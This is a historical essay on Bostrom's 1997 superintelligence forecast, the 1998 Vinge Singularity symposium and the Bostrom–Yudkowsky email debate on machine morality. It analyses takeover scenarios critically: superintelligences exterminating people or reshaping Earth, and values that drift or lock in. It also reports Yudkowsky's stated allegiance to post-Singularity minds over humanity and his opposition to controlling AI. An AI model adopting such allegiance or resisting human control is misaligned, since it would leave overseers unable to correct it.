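Bostrom argued more firmly than Moravec that the rest of the brain should waste at least as much of its capacity as the retina does, because detecting edges is a simpler and probably better optimised task than abstract thought. He therefore treated 10¹⁴ as a reasonable minimum. To reach it, programmers would have to replace groups of 1,000 neurons with something that needed much less computation. He conceded that they might not learn how until they had built a whole artificial brain without this saving.

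Memory seemed less of a problem to Bostrom. Computers had always come with roughly one byte of memory for each operation per second, whereas a synapse handles about 100 signals a second and probably stores about one byte. A machine fast enough to simulate every neuron would therefore have more than enough memory.

### Counting the doublings

The fastest computer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² ops. Bostrom assumed that speeds would double either every 12 months, based on the latest figures, or every 18 months, the usual version of Moore's Law. Reaching 10¹⁴ ops requires a 67-fold increase, or about six doublings. The same calculation gives the other dates.

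| Target | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Bostrom's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ ops (Moravec) | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004–2008 |
| 10¹⁷ ops (rounded) | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | none |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ops (unrounded) | 17.3 | spring 2015 | end of 2023 | 2015–2024 |

Bostrom's later range matches only the unrounded product, so he seems to have calculated with 2.5 × 10¹⁷ and printed 10¹⁷. The rounding changes the date by only about two years because computing power grows exponentially. For the same reason, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only three to five years. Bostrom gave three years in version 1.1, which is right only for the faster growth rate, and corrected this in the revision.

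These dates are for the world's best supercomputer. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for a machine of that power, depending on their funding. Adding ten years to 2024 puts the slowest case at 2034, which is close to the "first third of the next century" in his abstract.

The forecast's weak point is its extrapolation of Moore's Law. Bostrom wrote that the law had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, or after 2012. That period covers his lower range but none of his upper range. He argued that the law had already survived the changes from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He expected chip makers to reach the limits of silicon in about 2007, and he listed techniques that might carry the law past them, including X-ray lithography, chips with more layers, new materials such as gallium arsenide, and many processors working in parallel.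 These techniques make continued growth plausible but are little help in predicting its speed, and Bostrom himself observed that studies of what is physically possible don't show when someone will do it.

### Software from neuroscience

Bostrom argued that superintelligence would need software as well as hardware. The AI project CYC had spent over a decade having people type in facts and rules of thumb, but he doubted that this approach would persuade sceptics of superintelligence. He proposed copying the way the brain learns, which would require enough computing power, the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input. Cameras, microphones and robot limbs could already supply the input.

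Bostrom compared two candidate learning rules. Backpropagation adjusts each connection in a network according to how much it contributed to an error. It worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but training times rose steeply with size, and someone had to supply the correct answer for every output. Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, doesn't require correct answers and is closer to biology. In December 1997 Bostrom called it "perfectly scaleable", but in the revised text he wrote only that it might scale better and would probably need rewards and other rules alongside it. He guessed that the brain used perhaps two or three learning rules, and that scientists were not far from knowing them.

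Bostrom was more worried about the brain's initial structure. If each human ability depended on its own complicated, evolved wiring, engineers would have a vast amount to copy. Bostrom gave several reasons to doubt that it does. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and even across species. Finally, human intelligence outstripped that of other apes too quickly for much new detail to have evolved in the cortex.

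The findings on ferrets and Braille readers are good evidence that one part of the cortex can take over another's function, and therefore that much of the cortex learns by a common method. They do not show what that method is or how long it will take to find. Bostrom admitted that some older brain regions, such as the hippocampus, have functions that no other part can take over. The evolutionary argument applies only to the difference between humans and other apes. An ape's brain also took a very long time to evolve, and nobody in 1997 could build one.

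Bostrom estimated that it would take about 15 years, until around 2012, to understand the brain well enough to use its basic principles in a computer, which would not require understanding it completely. He called this "a wild guess", but supported it by pointing out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed 15 years before and that better scanners, electrodes and drugs were on the way.

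In the revised text, Bostrom also answers people who took the stagnation of AI in the 1970s and 1980s as a sign that it would never work. Following Moravec, he blamed the hardware. Computers had become much cheaper, but AI budgets shrank as fast. Researchers went from $10 million machines in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, and were stuck at about one MIPS, the power of an insect's brain. Hanson objected that many researchers had chosen problems limited by the amount of knowledge in a program, where faster machines would not help. If speed were all that mattered, he added, sponsors should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but held that computing power determined the pace of progress under existing conditions. Moravec's concession weakens Bostrom's argument only a little,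 because inadequate hardware can explain the past failures without being the only thing that AI lacked.

### From human level to superintelligence

In version 1.1, Bostrom gave this step two short paragraphs. He wrote that AI would help build better AI, which would help build still better AI. Machines could also copy skills from one another, and a builder might combine the best parts of several into one. In his conclusion, he added that nanotechnology would probably lead quickly to superintelligence too, a remark he later removed.

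In the revised text, Bostrom argued that faster hardware alone would turn a human-level AI into a superintelligence. If hardware doubles in speed after 18 months, an AI moved to the new hardware thinks twice as fast. After a few more doublings it is what he called a "weak superintelligence", with the abilities of a human brain but much greater speed. Five doublings at this rate take seven and a half years and make the AI 32 times as fast. Unlike Yudkowsky, he did not shorten the later doublings, so he did not predict infinite speed. He also expected funding to rise once AI reached human level, because each further improvement would be worth much more.

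Copying may be the strongest of these points. A human expert takes decades to train, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Once one AI has mastered a field, others can load its program or its connection strengths and immediately perform as well. That makes it hard to see how AI could stay at human level for long, although Bostrom did not say how many years the transition would take.

### What the revision changed on danger

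In October 1997 Bostrom planned to discuss whether people could control a superintelligence. The finished paper discusses this in one paragraph of a section about demand and in two sentences of the conclusion. He rewrote both passages for the revised text.

| Point | Version 1.1, December 1997 | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | "dangers to the continued existence of the human species" | "might be seen to pose a threat" to human supremacy and even survival |
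| Strong political opposition | "easy to imagine" | "conceivable" |
| What people dispute | Whether there are feasible ways to contain the danger | Whether programming the machines' motives can make them obedient or at least harmless |
| The guarantee in the conclusion | "perpetual obedience" | Never harming human beings |
| Without a guarantee | "my guess" is that people will build them anyway | People will "probably" build them nevertheless |

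Version 1.1 also uses the terms "artilect", the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's short form of "artificial intellect", and "artilect revolution". It mentions his prediction of a great war between "cosmists", who would want to build such minds, and "terras", who would want development to stop. None of this is in the revised text.

The revision is calmer and presents the danger as something that people might perceive, but it is also more exact about the remedy. In December 1997 Bostrom wrote only of containing the danger, whereas the revised text locates the problem in the machines' goals. It also replaces obedience with harmlessness, which matters because a perfectly obedient machine would do terrible things if its owner told it to, so a machine that never harmed anyone would have to refuse some orders.

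In both versions Bostrom expected people to go ahead without any guarantee. Each step would bring profits and better medicines, armies would want the technology too, and there was no natural point at which opponents could call a halt. Some people would not mind if machines gradually displaced humans, and others would be so strongly driven by profit, curiosity or ideology that a ban would fail. In 1993 Vinge had made much the same argument about competition. Neither version explains why a superintelligence might harm anyone, and Bostrom did not use his own analysis of the autopotent machine, which could have been a starting point for an explanation.

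### The postscripts and the outcome by 2026

Bostrom tracked the progress of hardware against his forecast. In October 1998 he reported that the US government had ordered a machine of 10¹³ ops for 2000, which was on schedule or slightly ahead. In August 2000 he wrote that IBM's Blue Gene would exceed 10¹⁵ ops in about 2005. He also proposed measuring progress by the computing power that a fixed sum, such as $100 million, could buy. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, a later article, he assumed a slower doubling time of two years and still expected supercomputers to reach the upper estimate before 2019. That date follows if one starts from Blue Gene's promised 10¹⁵ ops in 2005.

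By October 2005 Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ ops, about a quarter of what Bostrom had expected in 2000. It had still exceeded Moravec's estimate, well within the range of 2004 to 2008. The same postscript describes Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in much greater detail than Bostrom had assumed. He calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level would take 2 × 10¹⁹ ops, which corresponds to about a million columns, or 10¹⁰ neurons. With the 10¹¹ neurons he assumed in his paper, the figure would be ten times higher. His figure of 10¹⁷ ops was therefore an upper limit only for a simplified brain.

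The later hardware dates were also accurate. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ ops in 2018, and Japan's Fugaku passed 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, both within the forecast's range of 2015 to 2024. From the machine of December 1997 to Fugaku, speed doubled about every 15 months. Speed per dollar, the measure Bostrom preferred from 2000 on, doubled more slowly, because Fugaku cost about a billion dollars, roughly ten times the price of the largest machine on order in 1997.

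The forecast for brain science was wrong. In 2012 neuroscientists did not know the brain's learning rules or its initial structure well enough to build a human-level mind from them, and they still do not in 2026. Blue Brain's best-known result, in 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex.

AI advanced through backpropagation, which Bostrom had thought unpromising. In 2012, the year by which he had guessed neuroscience would be advanced enough, a network trained with backpropagation won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Engineers still use it to train the leading models of 2026. Its need for a teacher turned out to be less of an obstacle than he expected, because a language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and the text supplies the right answer. Bostrom was right that a general learning method with enough hardware and data could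 do without hand-written knowledge, but he expected that method to come from neuroscience.

In a March 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that the abstract had promised to outline "the case for" superhuman AI in the first third of the century, and that he had not meant to deny there was a case against it. Overall, he gave it less than a 50% chance by 2033. This is less confident than "Predictions from Philosophy?" but does not strictly contradict it, because that paper's 40-year period ends four or five years later. The period for the main forecast ends in 2033, seven years from now.

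### References and acknowledgements

The reference list of version 1.1 is mostly neuroscience, plus works by Moravec and de Garis. Bostrom did not cite Good, Vinge or Yudkowsky there, or name them in the revised text, even where he described machines that build better machines, as Good had in 1965. All three are also missing from the much longer reference list in "Predictions from Philosophy?". Good's term appears only indirectly, in a sentence about "ultra-intelligent machines" that Bostrom quoted from Moravec.

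Bostrom knew of at least two of them. In *Re: Black Goo*, on 1 September 1997, Bostrom (1997) discussed Vinge's Singularity with Clemmensen, who had defined it as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom replied that by this definition it would not occur for anyone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction, however fast the world was changing. Five weeks later Yudkowsky sent Bostrom the address of his own essay. The archive does not show whether Bostrom read it before December. Bostrom's forecast uses neither the essay's shrinking doubling times nor its account of smartness, and members of the list worked out figures like Yudkowsky's 10¹⁷ for themselves.

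Bostrom mostly acknowledged help from people on the list. He thanked Finney, Hanson, Sandberg, Carl Feynman and Peter McCluskey for "very helpful suggestions" on earlier versions. Some had discussed these subjects in public that year. In June, Feynman (1997) warned in *Re: Deep Blue colmun in TIME, May 19th* that Moore's Law could end without notice, as progress in air travel had. In October, Finney debated with Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Genius Dogs*, whether simulated evolution could produce AI. In "Predictions from Philosophy?", Bostrom thanked more than twenty people, but not Yudkowsky. They included Drexler, Wei Dai and Sullivan, who had argued with Yudkowsky the previous winter.

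## Both authors comment on Vernor Vinge's Singularity, 1998

In the summer of 1998, Bostrom and Yudkowsky each wrote a short comment on Vinge's idea of the Singularity for an online symposium that Robin Hanson organised. Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine it critically. He drew up a list of 34 people, himself included, and 13 of them wrote comments. Good, Drexler, Minsky and Moravec were on the list but did not contribute. Vinge then replied to each comment, and from 6 to 20 September he, the commentators and anyone else interested debated the subject on the Extropian mailing list.

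Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, told the list on 17 August that the comments, which he had limited to 1,500 words each, were already on his website. The two texts therefore show what Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought at nearly the same date. Yudkowsky may have revised his slightly afterwards, because it mentions an earlier ending that he had replaced.

### Bostrom's three claims and the track hypothesis

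Bostrom agreed with much of what Vinge had written and considered the Singularity one of the more likely scenarios, though not a certainty. In "Singularity and Predictability", the comment that More and Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, later reprinted, he pointed out that people used the word for at least three different things:

- *Verticality*: technology reaches a point at which it develops extremely fast.
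- *Superintelligence*: people create superhuman artificial intelligence.
- *Unpredictability*: there is a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to Vinge's definition of the Singularity. Vinge replied that he saw Verticality as just a plausible side effect of superintelligence. His own position was that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that the progress after it will be harder to understand than any in the past.

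Bostrom still expected that either superintelligence or nanotechnology would lead fairly soon to the other. Nanotechnology would provide hardware more powerful than a brain, and he guessed that neural networks or simulated evolution would then produce a superintelligence, perhaps within a few years. If the software proved too hard to write, people could upload outstanding human brains and run them faster. Nanotechnology alone would bring very fast progress but no Singularity, because people would still have to design every complicated machine themselves.

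Bostrom was much more doubtful about Unpredictability, the claim that people cannot know anything about the world after the Singularity. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they could not tell how their actions would affect the outcome. Bostrom thought some predictions were fairly safe, such as that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere that grew at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He therefore rejected Vinge's suggestion that alien civilisations are too strange for us to interact with, although in August 1996 he had himself suggested that advanced beings might expand in ways we cannot see.

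He then outlined an argument that people could predict a great deal more:

1. People will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so they can influence what these minds value.
2. A superintelligence will not change its most fundamental values.
3. Its technology will be advanced enough to make the world conform to those values.
4. Anyone who can work out what its creators will value can therefore work out what the world will become.

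The second premise conflicts with the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt" and choose a worthier goal. Bostrom answered that this tendency is at most a law of human psychology and need not apply to a superintelligence. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one. In 2003 he used paperclips in a similar example.

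The park benches illustrate that a mind can be very intelligent and still have a pointless goal, but not that it would keep that goal. His January 1997 post on motivation would fill this gap, since a machine that wants benches has no reason to stop wanting them, but he did not repeat the argument here.

The argument also depends on the creators making no serious mistake. Bostrom accepted that they might accidentally build a superintelligence with values they had not intended. He did not discuss how likely that was, what such a mistake might look like or how to prevent it.

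From these premises Bostrom arrived at what he called the *track hypothesis*. He expected only a few values to be serious candidates, those that many of the most influential people would hold when the first superintelligence appeared. Each value *v* has an *attractor*, the state of the world *s* that maximises *U*ᵥ(*s*), the amount of good in *s* as measured by *v*. According to the hypothesis, once events are on the track to an attractor, they will inevitably end there, with all matter in the colonised region arranged to contain as much of the chosen value as possible.

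Even if we knew the value, we might not know what the future would look like. It might be very hard to calculate which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and harder still to imagine what that much pleasure feels like. Bostrom allowed that in this sense posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

If the track hypothesis is true, small mistakes are more dangerous than Bostrom acknowledged. Suppose the creators want people to be happy, but specify a pattern of brain activity that accompanies happiness. In today's world, the two nearly always occur together. A superintelligence that rearranges all available matter to maximise the pattern could produce it in vats of tissue, with no people at all. A weaker machine with the same flaw would do limited harm, and someone could correct it. But on Bostrom's hypothesis, the flawed value has its own attractor, and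 the world ends up there.

### Yudkowsky's allegiance and the interim goal system

Yudkowsky opened his comment by warning that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He did not know whether a Singularity improves the race that brings it about or takes its members apart for spare atoms. He would balance the interests of both sides for as long as he could, but if it came down to "Us or Them", he was with Them, the *Post-Singularity Entities* (PSEs), his name for the superintelligent minds that would exist afterwards.

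He expected the Singularity to have two stages. In the first, minds that exceed human ability in at least one area speed up progress, and there is a threat of war with nanotechnology, which would be even less sane than nuclear war. This stage could last a generation. These minds then write a *seed AI*, a program that can improve its own design and may begin far below human level. In the second stage, the seed AI uses each improvement to find the next and becomes superintelligent, possibly within a fraction of a second.

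Yudkowsky wrote that a quick Singularity through AI alone would avoid the dangers of the first stage. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target date, not a prediction. When a list member, den Otter, proposed reaching superintelligence by gradually uploading and enhancing people instead, Yudkowsky answered, "Too damn slow." He thought improving the brain would probably take more than a decade. Less than two years earlier, he had wanted to enhance people first and doubted that an unenhanced human could design an AI.

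His argument that the Singularity is a good thing has three premises:

1. Questions of morality are questions of truth, so there is an ultimate good to discover.
2. Yudkowsky could not work out what it is.
3. PSEs will be better able to work it out, more likely to be influenced by it and better equipped to bring it about.

He concluded that creating PSEs is the best thing to do for now, whatever the ultimate good turns out to be. He argued that if the Singularity were evil, PSEs would realise this too and act accordingly. If they exterminated you, their reasons would be so compelling that you would kill yourself if you had their intelligence.

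Yudkowsky knew that all of this depended on the first premise. The alternative he described was that morality is arbitrary, differs between observers and comes from evolution rather than logic. In that case, he wrote, "I could be suicidally wrong", although immortality and godhood might be worth the risk. This possibility did not change his mind, because he gave goals supported by reason, "even hypothetical rational goals", precedence over arbitrary ones.

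This works like a wager. If there is an objective good, creating PSEs serves it. If there is none, creating them loses nothing of objective value. Only the first case therefore matters to the decision, however improbable it is. But the wager only works for someone who gives no weight to wishes that reason alone does not support, such as the wish to stay alive, because anyone who gives them even a little weight has something to lose in the second case.

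Yudkowsky wanted an AI to reason in the same way. In an *interim goal system*, an AI without a fixed final goal from its programmers reasons that it does not yet know what is good, that a more intelligent mind would be more likely to find out, and that it should therefore become more intelligent in the meantime. Greater intelligence is a *subgoal*, which the AI wants only because it serves another goal that the AI has yet to discover.

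Yudkowsky also recommended the design as a safety precaution. He called it "a hideously bad idea" to program an AI with arbitrary goals, because the symbols that express a goal can change their meaning. An AI that is supposed to serve humans might come to count robots as humans, or extermination as service. He credited this point to the science-fiction writers Greg Egan and Isaac Asimov. He admitted that an interim goal system can go wrong too, but said that the reasoning behind its goals then collapses and the AI becomes inert, while an AI with an imposed goal carries on however irrational it has become. He concluded that programmers should never lie to an AI or try to control it except with "truthful logic". He listed "imposing arbitrary coercions on AIs" with nuclear war among the ways civilisations die out.

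### Testing each argument against the other

The park-bench example is an objection to Yudkowsky's third premise. A superintelligence that wants only to make benches might discover the moral truth, if there is one, and go on making benches. Knowing what is good is different from wanting to do it, and Yudkowsky did not explain why PSEs would be more likely than people to let that knowledge influence them. The two men argued about this by email that December.

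An AI with an interim goal system partly escapes the objection, because its programmers have not given it any other final goal that could compete with the good. In Bostrom's terms, however, its creator has given it a fundamental value, which is to find out what is good and do it. It therefore fits his argument, provided there is a good for it to discover.

If nothing is good, Yudkowsky's safeguard may come too late. The AI would become inert only after it gave up searching for what is good, and until then it would have a reason to increase its intelligence. In the same comment, Yudkowsky imagined the last sunrise "before the Earth and Sun are reshaped into computing elements". An AI could reshape them to think harder about the question, killing everyone before it concluded that nothing is good.

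Errors would probably not make the AI stop, either. Some would break its chain of reasoning, but others would only lead it to a different conclusion. "Intelligence" is a symbol too, for example, and an AI that came to understand it as the number of its processors would have a coherent reason to keep building more.

Yudkowsky's point about symbols is in turn a good objection to Bostrom, who assumed that a superintelligence with the right values would keep them. It might keep the words that describe its goal but lose their meaning, without ever deciding to change the goal. This is a specific way a superintelligence could end up with values its creators did not intend, whereas Bostrom had mentioned only "a serious mistake". Yudkowsky used the point only to argue against imposing goals.

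Bostrom was more consistent about prediction. Yudkowsky thought that people base their expectations on evolution, everyday physics and game theory, and that none of these would survive the Singularity. Asked what life would be like afterwards, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Yet he predicted that PSEs would look for the good and act on it. If people could predict nothing about PSEs, they would have no grounds for calling the Singularity good.

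Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment and thought this should make him careful. He noted that many successful ideologies had claimed something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either claim was true, though sometimes both are. He also warned more concretely than Bostrom about the danger to people. In his reply to Sandberg, he imagined two states that each believed the first to reach superintelligence would win forever. They would spy on each other with better and better technology and take very big chances in the final hours. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

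### Sullivan on what only greater minds could know

Yudkowsky wanted to leave the search for the good to PSEs because he thought they could discover things that people could not. Damien Sullivan had disputed this in a 1996 reply on the list. His contribution to the symposium was that reply with a short introduction, so it answers "Staring into the Singularity" and not the 1998 comment.

Yudkowsky believed that the Powers could explain why anything exists. Sullivan saw nothing to suggest that this was "anything more than religious faith". He used an image from Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a square contains all truths and a branching tree inside it contains those that a system can derive. He argued that if the tree is all of human knowledge, a newborn Power might find every branch obvious and quickly add several more layers, but it would still be inside the square, where people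 could follow it.

Dogs probably have some built-in sense of number but cannot think about numbers beyond it, whereas people have gone beyond theirs, as far as the mathematics of infinite numbers. Sullivan concluded that a Power that grasped infinite numbers by instinct would be "rather philosophically unprofound", though he admitted he might never know if he was wrong. Vinge agreed with him about first causes and did not expect superhuman minds to explain them.

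Even if Sullivan was right, a mind that searches faster is still likely to find the good sooner, so his reply doesn't refute most of Yudkowsky's argument. But it casts doubt on what Yudkowsky wrote about extermination. If people can understand anything a PSE can, PSEs with compelling reasons to kill them could explain those reasons and wait for people to agree.

### Hanson and More on a sudden takeoff

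The participants disagreed most about how fast everything would happen. Bostrom's three claims make it possible to compare their positions.

| | Superintelligence | Verticality | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Plausible within years | Expects a very fast transition | Defends a mild version |
| Bostrom | Likely | Likely | Doubts it |
| Yudkowsky | Certain unless humanity dies out first | Possibly a fraction of a second | Accepts it |
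| Hanson | Expects a wider variety of minds within a century | Sees no good argument for it | Rejects it |
| More | Possible, but perhaps long after human-level AI | Rejects it | Expects most old rules to survive for years |

More had no doubt that people would one day build human-level AI, but he did not expect superintelligence to follow immediately. He argued that human-level intelligence already existed in humans, and cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. Faster hardware would easily make a human-level AI think faster, but Vinge himself had observed that a very fast dog still cannot play chess. A fast human-level mind would also have to wait for experiments and for slower people to cooperate, and humans could match it by dividing the work among many researchers.

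His second objection was economic. A superintelligence would need money and the help of others to change the world, and it would mostly have to work at the pace of large organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly rose. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

Hanson examined the idea that smarter minds create still smarter minds faster. He described an engineer who repeatedly redesigns herself to be 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard, each improvement takes less time than the last, as in Yudkowsky's doublings, and an engineer whose first improvement takes a month becomes infinitely intelligent after 101 months. But if each improvement is 1% harder than the last, each takes a month, and her intelligence doubles about every six years.

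Hanson thought the record favoured the view that further improvements get harder to make. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so further years of schooling eventually add less. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century but had not accelerated. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's Law, because the chips had become harder to design. Economics also doesn't offer much support for a simple link between intelligence and growth. If everyone could suddenly calculate faster, production would jump once but would not necessarily grow faster afterwards.

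Yudkowsky answered More on the second day of the debate. In *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he called More's first point "the best objection raised" because it could be answered using cognitive science. His reply consists of extracts from *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a web page subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses".

In the reply, a seed AI's *power* (the computing power available to it) and *efficiency* (how well its program uses that power) together determine its *intelligence*. A more intelligent AI can write better code for itself, which raises its efficiency and makes it more intelligent still. Whether this leads to runaway growth depends on the size of each successive gain. If a 1% gain in intelligence enables the AI to gain another half a per cent, then a quarter, and so on, the gains level off at a total of about 2%. If each gain leads to a larger one,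 the AI takes off.

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to get stuck until it understood its own architecture, and then to "snap" upwards, past the human level without stopping there. He considered two cases:

- If human programmers work clumsily, the first seed AI might need 100 times the power of a brain. Once it became as efficient as a brain, its old intelligence would take up only 1% of its power. It could use the rest to become far more intelligent and invent nanotechnology.
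- If human programmers work very efficiently, the seed AI might need only a tenth of a brain's power and have nothing in reserve. It could then stay at the human level for years while hardware improved. He thought that ten years was the upper limit.

He conceded that human level might be a natural stopping point, because nearly all people have roughly the same intelligence. But he did not think More could infer this from human scientists' failure to raise intelligence, since people cannot rewrite their own brains. An AI with human-level intelligence that could rewrite its own program would also have a computer's speed at routine tasks, so it would already be more capable than a human.

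This is a good answer to More's question of why AIs should do better than human scientists, but it assumes an AI that can read and understand its own program. Bostrom expected superintelligence to come from methods such as neural networks, whose abilities depend on vast numbers of connection strengths that nobody wrote and that are much harder to interpret than program code. Yudkowsky also had no measurements of how efficiency rises with intelligence, and he acknowledged that the right amount of power could produce a bottleneck almost anywhere.

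He answered the economic objection by arguing that nanotechnology would let a superintelligence act without waiting for factories or companies. Max More had allowed for this only if nanotechnology came before superintelligence. Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology quickly. None of them estimated how many slow experiments this would take, although the strength of the objection depends on that number.

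### The dispute over method

Hanson had wanted to keep the debate to Vinge's concept. On 11 September, his nineteenth birthday, Yudkowsky replied that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test. He said people could argue about a specific design for a seed AI, but "battling analogies" would never settle anything. When Hanson objected, Yudkowsky wrote that he was asking about *Earth's* Singularity while Hanson was asking about Vinge's, and that Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it.

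Six days later, Hanson observed that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend sudden, very rapid economic growth. He asked which other cases of growing intelligence Yudkowsky would accept as comparable, and suggested several, including evolution, the growth of cities, scientific progress and the learning of children and animals. Yudkowsky named Moravec and Drexler as allies and stated his hypothesis that a mind with about five times human intelligence would move very quickly to nanotechnology and billions of times human intelligence.

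Hanson replied that "X times human power" had no clear meaning, since machines were already billions of times faster than people at arithmetic. He suggested measuring intelligence by the income a mind could earn from solving real problems. He also asked why, if so many experts agreed, he could not find a single coherent, editorially reviewed analysis in favour of explosive growth.

Hanson was right that words like "rapidly" need numbers, and Yudkowsky was right that no past economy contained minds that could rewrite themselves, so economic history cannot rule out a takeoff. But without comparable cases, Yudkowsky had very little evidence for one either. The same day, he argued from his own abilities instead, saying he believed the Singularity would happen "because I, personally, think I can do it". He wrote that, given as much computing power as a brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan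 Project, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

Bostrom's arguments received less scrutiny. Hanson did not respond to Bostrom's scenario of nanotechnology and uploads because he thought Vinge had explicitly disavowed it. Vinge then told the list that he did not consider it written off. He also ranked the possible outcomes, putting a very sudden takeoff first and no Singularity at all second, the latter because people might never learn to manage very complex software. Hanson gave up and wrote "O.K. Uncle". He had concluded that Vinge meant little more by the Singularity than that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

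### The 2013 reprint

More and Vita-More reprinted the symposium as a chapter of their anthology and stated that it first appeared in *Extropy Online* in 2000. The chapter contains only eight of the thirteen comments, including those by Bostrom, Hanson and More. The editors left out Yudkowsky's comment, along with those by Sullivan, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford. They also left out Vinge's reply.

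The chapter gives no reason for the omissions. Yudkowsky now calls his writing from those years obsolete, but that would not explain the other four. The book includes the park benches and the track hypothesis but leaves out the interim goal system and the words "suicidally wrong". A note at the end of the chapter directs readers to Hanson's website for Vinge's response and the posts from the list.

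## Their email debate on whether a superintelligence would be moral, 1998–1999

In his comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky left it to minds greater than his own to work out what is good, and he assumed that they would act on the answer. Bostrom disputed both points on the Extropian email list in December 1998, and the two argued for four days in a thread called "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?" (the Borg are a *Star Trek* species whose members share a single mind). They resumed the debate in February 1999, after Bostrom had published a long introduction to transhumanism. The last known post is from 3 March.

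### Yudkowsky's chain of logic

On 2 December a member of the list, Paul Hughes, told Yudkowsky that he would choose survival over logic every time. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the wish to survive was an arbitrary product of evolution, and that anyone who put it first was "embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". His own highest goal was the Singularity. It came from "a tight logic chain of minimal length", he wrote, and he defied anyone to produce a shorter one without assuming the conclusion. Another member asked to see the chain, and Yudkowsky posted it the next day:

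1. Start with no goals at all.
2. Either at least one goal has real value or none does. If none does, every choice is worth nothing, so this possibility can't favour one choice over another. You can therefore act as if something has value, without knowing what it is.
3. A superintelligence is the best means of finding out what has value, and it would then act on the answer. Creating one is therefore a subgoal with positive value.

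The second step is a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that something has value, and *V*(*a*) the value that action *a* would then have. The expected value of *a* is *p* × *V*(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0, which equals *p* × *V*(*a*). Since *p* multiplies the value of every action, it doesn't affect which of two actions is better unless it is zero. This is the wager from the Vinge comment, set out so that other people could check each step.

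Yudkowsky did not justify the third step. He thought its claims about superintelligence were too complex to defend in the post, but he considered them very probable and could not see what a superintelligence would do other than what was right.

He also listed two assumptions, which he called "Externalism". LA1 (for "logical assumption") is that moral questions have real answers, which are the same for every observer and don't depend on anyone's opinion. RA1 (for "rational assumption") is "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you." In an October 1997 post, *Ethics and Morality*, he had already expressed the second view by comparing people who face an ethical question to a Newtonian physicist who has to explain the true nature of time.

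Yudkowsky defended LA1 by arguing that if it was false, there was no true reason why he would be wrong to act as if it were true. The member who had asked for the chain pointed out that the right answers might differ from one observer to another and still bind each of them, in which case Yudkowsky could be wrong by the standard that applied to him. Yudkowsky did not claim to know that LA1 was true. When Finney asked him on 4 December whether an absolute morality really existed, he wrote that the only honest answer was "I don't know".

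### Bostrom's case for waiting a year

Bostrom joined the thread on 4 December. He called the argument interesting but unsound, because he thought RA1 was false. He wrote that people may not know the moral facts in detail or with certainty, but it doesn't follow that they know nothing about them. He said that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that together they could write down many more moral statements they all agreed on.

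Bostrom argued that if people already know a few simple moral truths, they can no longer assume they should bring about a Singularity whatever the consequences. For example, if postponing it by one year would dramatically raise the chances that everyone now alive would survive it, he felt "pretty sure" that waiting would be right. He thought it would be good to create superintelligent posthumans, but also good if present people got to become them.

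Yudkowsky answered three hours later. He would say only that such torture was "with at least 90% probability, not right", because intensity of experience might, for all he knew, be the ultimate good. He added that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He then gave two reasons against planning for people's survival. First, if keeping them alive was moral, the Post-Singularity Entities (PSEs) would be bound by the same reasoning, so nobody needed to arrange it in advance. Second, delay was dangerous. He did not care morally whether the Singularity came now or in a thousand years, but the longer it took, the more likely humanity was to destroy itself first. He had told Hughes two days earlier that as technology improves, destroying the world takes fewer resources, until one person with nanotechnology can do it, and that slower progress does not remove any of these dangers.

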